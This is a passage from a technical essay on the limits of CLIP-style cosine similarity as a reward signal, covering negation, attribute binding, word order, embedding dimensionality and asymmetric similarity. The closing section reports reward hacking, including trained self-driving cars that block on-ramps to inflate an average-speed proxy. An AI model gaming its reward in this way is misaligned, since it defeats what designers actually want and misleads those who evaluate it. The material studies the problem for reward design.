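Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives precision, the share of the outcome's features that are also in the goal. Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ gives recall, the share of the goal's features that are also in the outcome. For vectors of zeros and ones, cosine is the geometric mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $\sqrt{PR}$.

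| Score | Crowded picture (all 4, plus 5 extras) | Sparse picture (3 of 4, no extras) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.667 | 0.866 |
| Precision | 0.444 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.75 |
| Contrast model, α = 0.1, β = 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Contrast model, α = 0.5, β = 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

BERTScore computes precision and recall separately, so a designer who cares more about omissions can give recall more weight. This isn't possible with a single cosine between whole embeddings. But recall alone would be a poor reward, because an outcome that included every imaginable feature would get a perfect score.

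The last row of the table uses the weights from the toy train example, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, as Tversky expected for directional comparisons. If people are asked how similar the outcome is to the goal, the outcome is the subject and the features only it has are the extras, so they would penalise extras more than omissions. If they were asked how similar the goal is to the outcome, the roles would reverse, and with the same weights the crowded picture would score higher, 3.0 to 2.5.

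The asymmetries in the experiments were small, and these weights are invented. Still, a scorer could reproduce human similarity judgments perfectly and score the picture without the cup higher. Agreement with those judgments therefore doesn't show whether the scorer can detect that a goal was met.

### How far the example applies to CLIP

The example shows a property of the formula, not a measured error of CLIP. Real embeddings don't have one entry per feature, and their entries can be negative. A designer who could identify the entries for rugs and clocks could shrink them, and the crowded picture would then have the higher cosine too, but in practice the entries have no labels.

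CLIP also treats the goal and the outcome somewhat differently. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the geometric limits of such models, defines CLIP's text and image encoders as separate functions. They aren't interchangeable, even though the cosine is symmetric in the vectors they produce. A caption usually leaves out most of what its photo shows, but training still pulls the two together. The image encoder may therefore learn to give unmentioned background little weight, in which case extras would lower the score less than they do in the example. But training determines how much less, and the designer can't set the amount for a particular goal.

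A neural network can have separate weights for missing and extra features. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, built a version of the contrast model that a network can learn by ordinary training. They represent each feature as a vector $f_k$, and an object $x$ has that feature if $x \cdot f_k$ is positive. The features that $a$ has and $b$ lacks then add up to

$$f(A - B) = \sum_k (a \cdot f_k)\,\mathbb{1}[a \cdot f_k > 0 \text{ and } b \cdot f_k \le 0]$$

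The network learns the feature vectors along with $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An image model with this layer on top and its other weights frozen identified bird species with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 36.0% with a standard layer. Fine-tuning the whole model nearly eliminated the gap (83.7% against 83.6%). The experiments covered image recognition and language modelling, but did not use the layer as a reward. A designer who did so would still have to decide how heavily to penalize an omission, because weights learned for identifying birds are irrelevant to that choice.

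How much the missing control matters depends on the goal and the outcomes being compared. If the task is to copy a reference picture, extras are errors, so it makes sense to count them like omissions. If every outcome comes from the same camera in the same room, the extras barely vary and have little effect on the ranking. The risk is greater when outcomes differ widely in what else they contain, as generated images do, and greatest when the goal forbids something. If goals and outcomes are vectors of zeros and ones, a harmless rug and a forbidden dog both get a 0 in the goal, so adding either one to the outcome lowers the cosine by the same amount.

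### Training settles which features count

A cosine score also doesn't account for what the alternatives are. Someone choosing between a red pill and a blue one can see that only the colour is left to decide. An encoder embeds each picture separately, so it represents the red pill's colour the same way whether the alternative is a blue pill or a bicycle.

GRPO normalises each score against the others in its group, so if the pictures differ only in the colour of the pill, even a cosine gap of 0.01 becomes a full-sized advantage. But this only rescales the total score and doesn't give colour more weight relative to lighting or background. If those vary too, their effect on the score may hide a small difference in colour.

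The relative weight of colour comes from contrastive training. For image $i$ and a wrong caption $j$, the slope of the loss with respect to their cosine is

$$\frac{\partial L_i^{I \to T}}{\partial (v_i \cdot t_j)} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\tau}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model currently gives the wrong caption. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.01, the right caption had a cosine of 0.30, and the wrong one, at 0.20, got a probability of only about 0.00005. If the wrong caption were at 0.29, its probability would be 0.27, and training would push the pair apart about 6,000 times as hard. A caption that is nearly right, such as the same scene with another colour, therefore teaches the model far more than an unrelated one, but only if it appears in the batch.

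This resembles Tversky's diagnosticity. In contrastive training, the items to sort are the captions and images in the batch, and a feature lowers the loss only if it helps tell them apart. The comparison is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, and it doesn't depend on whether diagnosticity explains human judgments.

Tversky thought that people regroup items whenever the list changes, but an encoder stops adjusting when training ends. It keeps the features that helped it sort random batches of web captions. A reward designer then applies it to outcomes that may all be attempts at the same goal, and so may differ in ways that rarely mattered in training.

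### Word order

Training on ordinary batches does little to teach a model word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, showed this with retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. They scrambled the captions in two standard collections, with 5,000 and 1,000 test images, in several ways, including shuffling all the words. In a separate test, they left the captions unchanged but cut each image into rows, columns or nine square patches and shuffled the pieces.

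Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were only slightly worse at retrieving images when the words in the captions were shuffled. The test collections contain few images whose captions use the same words in a different arrangement. If only one photo shows a horse eating grass, the words "horse", "eating" and "grass" are enough to find it in any order. Because contrastive training is also a retrieval task, they argue that a model can reach a low loss while treating a caption as a bag of words, ignoring word order.

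CLIP did poorly on a test that depended on word order. When choosing between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", it was right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It is still somewhat sensitive to word order. Given a real caption and four scrambled versions, it picked the real one 46% of the time on one collection and 59% on the other, against 20% for guessing.

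The retrieval results show that a model could do well without using order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that this is why CLIP failed to learn order, but the results don't prove this. The hypothesis gained support when they fine-tuned CLIP with word-swapped captions as negatives and its score on questions like the horse-and-grass one rose to 81%.

### Negation

Missing a "not" is worse than missing word order, because it can turn a goal into its opposite. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a set of 79,000 test examples with images, videos and medical scans. In its multiple-choice part, a model picks the true description of an image from four options. Each option says that one thing is in the image, that another is not, or both, as in "This image includes A but not B."

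On everyday photos from one collection, CLIP chose correctly 39% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On another, it got 82% of the questions right when the correct answer stated what was in the photo, but only 3% when it stated what was absent. A score that far below chance points to a systematic error. For a photo with a dog and no cat, the true option is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the false ones is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will score the false option higher because it mentions the dog. A reward based on the prompt "a kitchen with no people" could likewise be higher for kitchens with people in them.

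Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did two newer models of the same kind. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores between 23.9% and 31.5% on the everyday photos for nine unmodified models from the CLIP, EVA-02 and SigLIP families. One of these, a CLIP model the same size as the one that scored 39% in the original test, got 24.4%, so the exact figures depend on the set-up, but all of them are low.

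Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data. People write captions about what a picture shows and seldom mention what is absent. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, counted negations in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. They found negations in 0.70% of the captions, and often these had nothing to do with the picture, as in an article title about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

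Rarity may be only part of the explanation. That 0.70% amounts to 2.9 million captions, or about 230 in a random batch of 32,768. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Without the pair, the model can usually match a caption to its image by the nouns.

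They also found that CLIP doesn't lose the negation entirely. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using the internal states of CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time for all three sizes of CLIP. It might only be detecting words such as "no", which is easier than working out what they apply to. But the result suggests that at least some of the failure comes from how the final embedding uses the information. A text-only model that Alhamoud and colleagues examined did place affirmative and negated captions in separate regions, so embeddings can represent negation.

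How much a missed negation damages a reward depends on how often the forbidden object appears. Sammani and colleagues had a vision-language model check the top image that CLIP retrieved for each negated caption in NegBench. The image matched the rest of the caption in 47.2% of cases, and in 40.3% it both matched the rest and lacked the forbidden object. Most images that matched the rest of the caption therefore satisfied the negation too. This may have been largely luck, since Kim and colleagues point out that such images seldom contain the forbidden object anyway.

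Kim and colleagues removed that luck by building sets of photos that all contain the requested object, with some also containing the forbidden one. For "a car is present but no traffic light", the top five results from a large SigLIP2 model all had traffic lights. Across the nine models, the average ranking score on such queries was between 61 and 63 out of 100. A random order would score roughly 50 if the two groups of photos were the same size. A system in training can also produce the forbidden object, so a designer can't count on that object staying rare.

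These tests cover models with separate encoders for images and text. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) describes a newer type of embedder, built by adapting vision-language models that follow instructions. The results for CLIP and its relatives don't show how well these newer embedders handle negation.

### Letting the context change the weights

A score doesn't have to treat every comparison alike. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, trained a model whose similarity score for two images depends on a third image, which serves as context. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the embeddings of the two images and $c$ is the context, the similarity is

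$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

A small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. If $A_c$ is the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary cosine, because the embeddings have length 1. If the matrix has different numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it gives each dimension its own weight, much as Nosofsky's models do. The network can also strengthen or weaken combinations of dimensions.

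The task was to find the odd one out of three images, in one example a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A fixed score grouped the canoe with the cart, as vehicles, and rejected the dog. When the context was a picture of a deer, the context-sensitive model grouped the dog with the horse and rejected the canoe, matching the human choice.

Born and colleagues tried this with three image models, each in its original form and in a version fine-tuned to match human similarity judgments. For a fair comparison, they also trained a fixed transformation of each embedding on the same data. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

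| Image model | Unchanged embedding | Fixed transformation | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Adding context improved results by 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation. The gain was about as large for the human-aligned versions, so fitting an embedding to general human judgments did not make up for the missing context.

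The gain is harder to interpret because people never picked an odd one out. In the original study, they saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with one the person had not chosen, labelled the unchosen image the odd one out, and used the central image as the context. They acknowledge that this assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the third, which people never judged. Each trial also has only one person's answer.

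The central image therefore determined the right answer, and the fixed models were not given it. A tougher comparison would use a fixed embedding to reject whichever image was least similar to the central one, but the results don't include this test. The experiment is good evidence that context carries information missing from a fixed score between two images, but weaker evidence that changing the weights is the best way to use that information.

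For a reward, the context could be the instruction or the other outcomes in the group. That would need training data in which people judged whether outcomes met a goal, since these judgments were about resemblance. The score is also still symmetric. Exchanging $x_i$ and $x_j$ doesn't change it, so it can't penalize a missing cup more than an extra rug. Born and colleagues suggest adding asymmetry for tasks that compare an image with a reference, and comparing an outcome with a goal is one of those tasks.

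## Can one vector per image or text keep every distinction?

Kang and colleagues argue that better training captions won't cure CLIP's failures with word order and negation, because the problem is its use of a single unit vector for each image and each text. They claim to prove that no such space, however well trained, can represent basic content correctly and also represent any one of which attribute belongs to which object (attribute binding), where objects are, or what is absent. If they are right, no amount of training will make a reward based on the cosine between two such vectors reliable for goals that depend on these distinctions.

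### What the space would have to do

The argument considers a simplified case with no more objects than the embedding has dimensions, one typical picture of each object, and encoders that place every picture and text optimally. If even this case leads to a contradiction, the real one must too.

Write $i(x)$ for the embedding of a picture of object $x$, $t(x)$ for the embedding of its name, and $i(x_a)$ for a picture of $x$ with attribute $a$. Condition 1 covers basic content:

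$$i(x) \cdot t(x) > i(x) \cdot t(y), \qquad i(x,y) \cdot t(x) > i(x,y) \cdot t(z), \qquad i(x_a) \cdot i(x_b) > i(x_a) \cdot i(y)$$

A picture of a car must be closer to "car" than to "ball", a picture of a car with a ball must be closer to "car" than to "tree", and a red car must be closer to a black car than to a ball. A similar inequality applies to one object in two places.

Condition 2 covers binding:

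$$i(x_a) \cdot i(x_b) < 1, \qquad i(x_a) \cdot t(a) > i(x_b) \cdot t(a), \qquad i(x_a, y_b) \cdot i(x_b, y_a) < 1$$

Red and black cars must have different embeddings, and the red car's embedding must be closer to that of the word "red". A red car with a black ball must also have a different embedding from a black car with a red ball.

Condition 3 asks the same of space. Moving an object, or changing how two objects stand to each other, must change the embedding, and pictures that share a location or relation $g_1$ must be closer than pictures that don't:

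$$i(x, g_1, y) \cdot i(x, g_1, z) > i(x, g_1, y) \cdot i(x, g_2, z)$$

Condition 4 is about negation:

$$t(x) \cdot t(\neg x) < t(y) \cdot t(\neg x), \qquad i(x) \cdot t(\neg x) < i(x) \cdot t(y), \qquad t(x) \cdot t(y) < t(\neg x) \cdot t(\neg y)$$

To represent negation, an embedding must place "not a chair" further from "chair", and from a picture of a chair, than it places other texts. It must also place "not a chair" and "not a penguin" closer together than "chair" and "penguin", because most pictures fit both negated texts and no picture of a single object fits both "chair" and "penguin".

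### The binding proof

The proof first works out where a picture of two objects should go (Lemma 1). Kang and colleagues ask for the unit vector $z$ that is as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all $M-2$ others:

$$\max_{\|z\|=1} \; z \cdot \Big( i(x^1) + i(x^2) - \sum_{j=3}^{M} i(x^j) \Big)$$

They assume that the $M$ object vectors sum to about zero. The vectors other than $i(x^1)$ and $i(x^2)$ then add up to about $-(i(x^1)+i(x^2))$, so the best vector $z$ for a picture of both objects is $i(x^1)+i(x^2)$, scaled to length 1.

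Next comes the attribute. Condition 1 wants a red car to stay close to cars in general, so colour can only be a small shift away from the object's vector. Condition 2 wants the shift to lead toward the word "red". The proof uses the simplest vector that does both:

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a), \qquad p = -(1-\delta)\cos\theta + \sqrt{(1-\delta)^2 \cos^2\theta + 2\delta - \delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number, $\theta$ is the angle between the object and the attribute, and $p$ is whatever value makes the length 1.

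Suppose car, ball, red and black are four perpendicular unit vectors, used as coordinates in that order, and $\delta = 0.1$. Then $\cos\theta = 0$ and $p = \sqrt{0.19} = 0.436$, which gives

$$\text{red car} = (0.9,\ 0,\ 0.436,\ 0), \qquad \text{black ball} = (0,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0.436)$$

$$\text{black car} = (0.9,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.436), \qquad \text{red ball} = (0,\ 0.9,\ 0.436,\ 0)$$

Both pairs add up to (0.9, 0.9, 0.436, 0.436), which becomes (0.636, 0.636, 0.308, 0.308) when scaled to length 1. The two scenes therefore have the same embedding, and their cosine is exactly 1, but Condition 2 requires it to be less than 1. Any caption would get the same score with both scenes.

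### What the proof assumes

The calculation is correct, but its premises don't follow from the conditions, which are strict inequalities that a range of values can satisfy. The exact sum in Lemma 1 requires a stronger condition in their place, that the picture be as close as possible to its objects.

To see the difference, call the shared vector from the example $s$ and add a fifth direction $e$, perpendicular to the other four, that does nothing but record the pairing:

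$$i(\text{red car, black ball}) = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\; s + \epsilon e, \qquad i(\text{black car, red ball}) = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\; s - \epsilon e$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cosine between the scenes is $1 - 2\epsilon^2 = 0.98$. Each scene still has a cosine of 0.633 with "car" and zero with a perpendicular "tree". Conditions 1 and 2 both hold for these objects, so as written they don't contradict each other.

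Embeddings can preserve binding even if Lemma 1 is true, because the proof also assumes that redness shifts a car and a ball in exactly the same direction. Suppose instead that each combination has its own small component, so that "red car" is 0.9 car + 0.387 red + 0.2 $w$, where $w$ is a direction specific to red cars. If the other three combinations also have their own directions and scenes are exact sums, the swapped scenes have a cosine of 0.96.

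Kang and colleagues considered deviations of this kind by adding random noise to the vectors, and found that the cosine between swapped scenes stayed at about 1. But Condition 2 only requires a cosine below 1, which a value of about 1 can still satisfy. A trained encoder could also learn a specific extra component, whereas the noise was random.

Lemma 1 also has a gap, because the object vectors don't necessarily sum to zero. They do if they are spread perfectly evenly, but a thousand random unit vectors typically sum to a vector of length about 32, and two perpendicular ones sum to a vector of length 1.4. This leftover vector doesn't help the embedding represent binding, because it is the same for every scene.

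So the proof shows that an objective that depends only on which objects are present gives the encoder no incentive to represent binding if doing so lowers the scene's cosine with those objects even slightly. It doesn't show that one vector can't represent binding, or that the margin between right and wrong pairings must be small. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.3 widens that margin from 0.02 to 0.18 and lowers the scene's cosine with "car" only from 0.633 to 0.607. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), which builds on the same framework, argues that any rigorous account of the failure "must be conditional" on some assumption, and that the training objective's reward for binding almost disappears at web scale.

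### The proofs for space and negation

The spatial proof has the same weakness. Suppose one picture shows a cup to the left of a plate, both in the left half of the picture. In a second picture, both are still in the left half, but the cup is to the right of the plate. In a third, the cup is again to the left of the plate, but both are in the right half. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be what the three layouts add to the shared cup-and-plate vector. The first layout has the same half as the second and the same order as the third, so Condition 3 requires $e_1 \cdot e_2 > 0$ and $e_1 \cdot e_3 > 0$.

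Kang and colleagues again place each picture by maximising its closeness to the captions that fit and its distance from those that don't. Each caption in their set fits exactly one of the second and third pictures, so $e_3 = -e_2$, and $e_1 \cdot e_2$ and $e_1 \cdot e_3$ can't both be positive. The inequalities alone don't require $e_2$ and $e_3$ to be opposites. For example, if $e_2 = (1, 0)$, $e_3 = (0, 1)$ and $e_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$, both products are 0.71.

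For negation, they spread $M$ objects as evenly as possible, which makes the cosine between any two $-1/(M-1)$. They then place "not $x$" as far as possible from $x$, at $-i(x)$. Reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", and Condition 4 fails.

Adding a shared direction for "not" fixes this. Let $n$ be that direction, perpendicular to all the object vectors, and let "not a chair" be $-0.866\,i(\text{chair}) + 0.5\,n$. With 1,000 objects, the cosine between the two negated texts is then 0.249, and the cosine between the two plain texts is −0.001. "Not a chair" has a cosine of −0.866 with a picture of a chair, so the rest of Condition 4 also holds.

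The even arrangement keeps the average score of a true negated caption barely above zero. "Not a chair" fits all 999 other pictures, but no unit vector can have an average cosine above 1/999 with them. That would be a problem when choosing the best caption for a picture, since "penguin" would easily outscore "not a chair" on a picture of a penguin. It matters less for a reward with a fixed goal, because the picture of a chair still scores far below the rest.

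### How CLIP does in practice

CLIP does badly on the tasks the proofs describe, regardless of what the proofs establish. Kang and colleagues tested a mid-sized version, ViT-B/16, on pictures of simple coloured shapes, where a wrong description may give one shape the colour of another. It was right 20.2% of the time. On WhatsUp, a test of where objects stand relative to each other, it scored 30.5%. Chance is 25% on both tests. SigLIP, a later model of the same type, scored 13.3% and 26.0%.

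Scores near chance are equally consistent with a geometric limit and a failure of learning. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that "left" and "right" are the hardest spatial relations for vision-language models, and links this to how rarely they appear in captions. Both words leave the viewpoint ambiguous, so caption writers prefer "next to".

Scenes with many objects provide better evidence for the geometric account. If a picture's vector is the normalised sum of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, one for each object, its cosine with each object is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found that the average cosine between an everyday photo and the names of its objects does fall as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about the same as the average for pictures of random noise. A reward for one named object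 would therefore be weak in a cluttered scene, even with no binding involved.

They also concluded that retraining CLIP, fine-tuning it or re-projecting its embeddings can't help, and that only a score that uses more than one vector per image and text can. To check this, they fine-tuned CLIP on their own synthetic pictures, and it scored 25.5% on WhatsUp. A small network that took both embeddings as input scored 25.4%. These checks used a small training set and covered only spatial tests, and the conclusion is wrong for binding.

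### Binding inside each encoder

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether a CLIP image or text embedding, taken alone, contains the binding, meaning which colour belongs to which object. They used pictures and captions of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each type of object, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict that object's colour from the embedding. The test pairings, such as red with cube, never appeared in the probes' training data.

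They then gave CLIP a picture, its true caption and a version of the caption with the colours swapped, and checked which caption had the higher cosine similarity with the picture. Finally, they repeated this test after multiplying the text embedding by a learned matrix $A$, which made the score $i \cdot (A\,t)$. They trained $A$ with swapped captions as negatives and left CLIP unchanged.

| Test | Coloured shapes | Rendered animals | Chance |
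|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on image embedding | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Probe on text embedding | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| True or swapped caption, CLIP | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| True or swapped caption, with matrix $A$ | 95% | 94% | 50% |
| True or swapped caption, CLIP fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The 12% is a low baseline for the probes, because an embedding that records both colours but not which object has which would let a probe guess right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained control encoders to recognise colours without binding them to objects, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. CLIP's image embeddings clearly beat their control, but the 100% for texts is less striking next to the control's 85%. The image probes also did worse in crowded scenes, falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

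A further test placed a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so a list of the colours and shapes present couldn't reveal it. A linear classifier on the image embedding detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects present, but comparing the same embedding with captions did no better than chance.

Both embeddings can contain the pairing while their cosine misses it, because a dot product multiplies matching coordinates and the two embeddings may record the pairing along different directions. Suppose the image records it along $e$, as before, and the text records it along $f$, which is perpendicular to $e$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the true and swapped captions both score 0.99. Applying a matrix that turns $f$ into $e$ changes the scores to 1.00 for the true caption and 0.98 for the swapped one. The probes' weights support this explanation. On the coloured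 shapes, the cosine between the image and text probes was only 0.20, but it was 0.75 once $A$ had been applied to the text.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) helps explain why the probes work. It found that CLIP's embedding of a scene splits approximately into one part per object, and that subtracting one object's part and adding another's gives a usable embedding of the edited scene. This is close to the sum in Lemma 1. A sum can keep the binding if each part represents a whole object, such as "red car", rather than "red" and "car" separately.

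Each picture and each text still has just one vector after the matrix is applied, so the result contradicts the claim that re-projection can't restore binding, at least for synthetic scenes with two objects. Gains on real photos were smaller. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on a test of which object has which attribute, and from 63% to 82% on a test of relations. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects, and it helped with spatial relations only when Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on spatial examples.

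### A direction for negation

The shared "not" direction in the counterexample has a real counterpart. Sammani and colleagues, whose classifier could tell negated from plain captions inside CLIP's text encoder, used that classifier's weights as a direction and pushed the encoder along it. If $h$ is the encoder's internal state at some layer and $w$ is the direction at length 1, the new state is

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

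They did this at every layer, with $\alpha = 0.13$, and found that stronger pushes made results worse. They tested the method by searching 25,000 photos with 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. A vision-language model again judged the top photo for each query, and the share that met the whole query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million synthetic examples reached 53.1%. Two smaller judge models scored the fine-tuned version slightly higher, so the two methods perform about equally well.

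The gain matters because finding a signal in a model doesn't show that the signal affects its output. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that CLIP gets a negated attribute right on exactly the items where it gets the plain attribute wrong, as would happen if "not" had no effect on the score. After steering, information already in the encoder begins to affect the score.

The repair is still modest, because nearly half the queries failed and someone has to know that a query contains a negation before steering it. The direction is also the same for every query, so it can't specify what the query excludes. Adding it to the finished text embedding would change a given photo's score by the same amount whether the query excluded cashiers or dogs. Any handling of what a particular query excludes must therefore come from the layers that process the steered state.

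### How much fits in a vector

The vectors may still have too few dimensions. In the examples above, every combination of object and attribute had its own direction, and a world with 100 objects and 20 attributes has 2,000 combinations. One common version of CLIP has 512-dimensional embeddings, so those directions could not all be perpendicular to each other.

A bound on what fits comes from Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They consider $n$ documents and ask that every possible set of $k$ documents be the top $k$ for some query, with each member scoring at least $2\gamma$ above every outsider. They prove that the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

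$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The number of dimensions limits how many sets of documents can each have their own query. If document $i$ is only in one set and $j$ is only in another, the first set's query must score $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and the second set's query must score $j$ above $i$ by at least as much. This is possible only if the queries are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries then don't overlap, and only a limited number fit around the unit sphere in a given dimension. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, sets of two require at least 12 dimensions, sets of 100 at least 425, and sets of 1,000 at least 3,296.

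These are minimums, so Weller and colleagues also looked for the practical limit. They dropped the encoder and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable or the optimization failed. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound of 4. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions.

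The same reasoning applies to binding if each phrase like "red car" is a document and each picture of two objects is a query. Extrapolating the curve then gives about 73 dimensions for all pairs of 2,000 phrases. Real encoders have other things to store, but a shortage of dimensions is still unlikely to explain errors on two-object scenes. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) provides similar evidence for spatial relations, which CLIP models with 768-dimensional text encoders captured no better than one with a 512-dimensional text encoder.

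The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the margin $\gamma$. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, note that if any positive margin will do, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For $k = 2$, five numbers per document can therefore keep every pair among 1,000 documents apart. But the margin this construction guarantees is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to register, and a few changed pixels would erase it. Their main theorem shows that for nearly the best possible margin, about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ for large $k$, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to $k \log n$. Going from a thousand documents to a million therefore doubles the requirement.

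Trained models fall well short of these limits. In Weller and colleagues' LIMIT dataset, each document lists what a person likes, and each query, such as "who likes apples?", has two right answers. When searching 50,000 documents, most leading embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results. With only 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two results, although vectors adjusted directly, rather than produced by a model, solved that version in 12 dimensions.

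Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured this shortfall on 20 datasets by keeping each model's document vectors fixed and searching for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, the vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, but trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. The search used the right answers, so it shows only that such vectors exist. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, one large model answered its training queries perfectly but retrieved 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. A model that keeps a vector for every token retrieved 99.8%.

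This resembles what Koishigarina and colleagues found in CLIP. The embedding space can represent the distinction, but ordinary training doesn't produce an encoder that does so. For at least one artificial task, Wikum and colleagues prove that a small network could retrieve perfectly, but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than guessing.

### When cosine values are arbitrary

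All these arguments rest on the assumption that the angle between two embeddings is meaningful. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that this assumption fails for some models. They study recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the unnormalized dot product of their vectors.

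Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we divide the second coordinate of every film by 10 and multiply that of every user by 10, the factors cancel and the model's predictions stay the same. But the films are now at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine is 0.98, so they look nearly identical instead of unrelated.

Whether training allows this freedom depends on how it penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item vectors, every such rescaling is equally good, and in an extreme case each item has zero similarity to every other item. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues don't claim that they are the best measure of similarity. One of their remedies is to train on cosine similarity directly.

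CLIP's training fixes the length of every vector at 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that stretching one coordinate would generally change those lengths, so CLIP has no freedom to rescale coordinates in this way. Bouhsine accepts that the warning still applies when a model is trained on unrestricted dot products and its vectors are normalised afterwards.

The objection is therefore weak against CLIP rewards and stronger against text scores whose embeddings come from a model that wasn't trained to make cosine similarity meaningful. BERTScore, for example, takes its token embeddings from language models trained to predict missing words. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but prove their result only for linear models, so the extent of the problem in BERTScore would have to be tested.

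## How does optimisation turn a small scoring error into reward hacking?

Designers usually test a score on ordinary examples, such as captions that people wrote or the outputs of an untrained model. Training then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, and those outputs may look nothing like the test examples. A score can therefore closely match human judgements in testing and still reward the wrong outputs in training.

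*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants shorter journeys but rewards average speed, because the two go together in normal driving. After training on this reward, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps stood still. By total commute time, the result was about 25 times worse than normal driving.

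Their definition of reward hacking requires the training reward, called the proxy, to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as normal drivers or a model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. Nearly every proxy does that, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability in this sense whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

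### When success is rare

Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts meets the goal, and the scorer gives a high score to every success and to 1% of the failures. It is right about 99% of the time, yet 1,000 attempts produce one success and about ten failures with high scores, so about 91% of the high-scoring attempts are failures. If half of all attempts succeeded, only 1% of the high-scoring attempts would be failures. A test that pairs each right caption with one wrong caption has this even split, so it is a poor guide to tasks where success is rare.

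Training on this reward would still help. If the policy learned to produce only top-scoring attempts, and the same share of them succeeded as before, its success rate would rise from 0.1% to 9%.

The outcome is worse if the false positives score even slightly higher than the successes. Suppose successes score 0.30, false positives 0.31 and all other attempts 0.20. Many training methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

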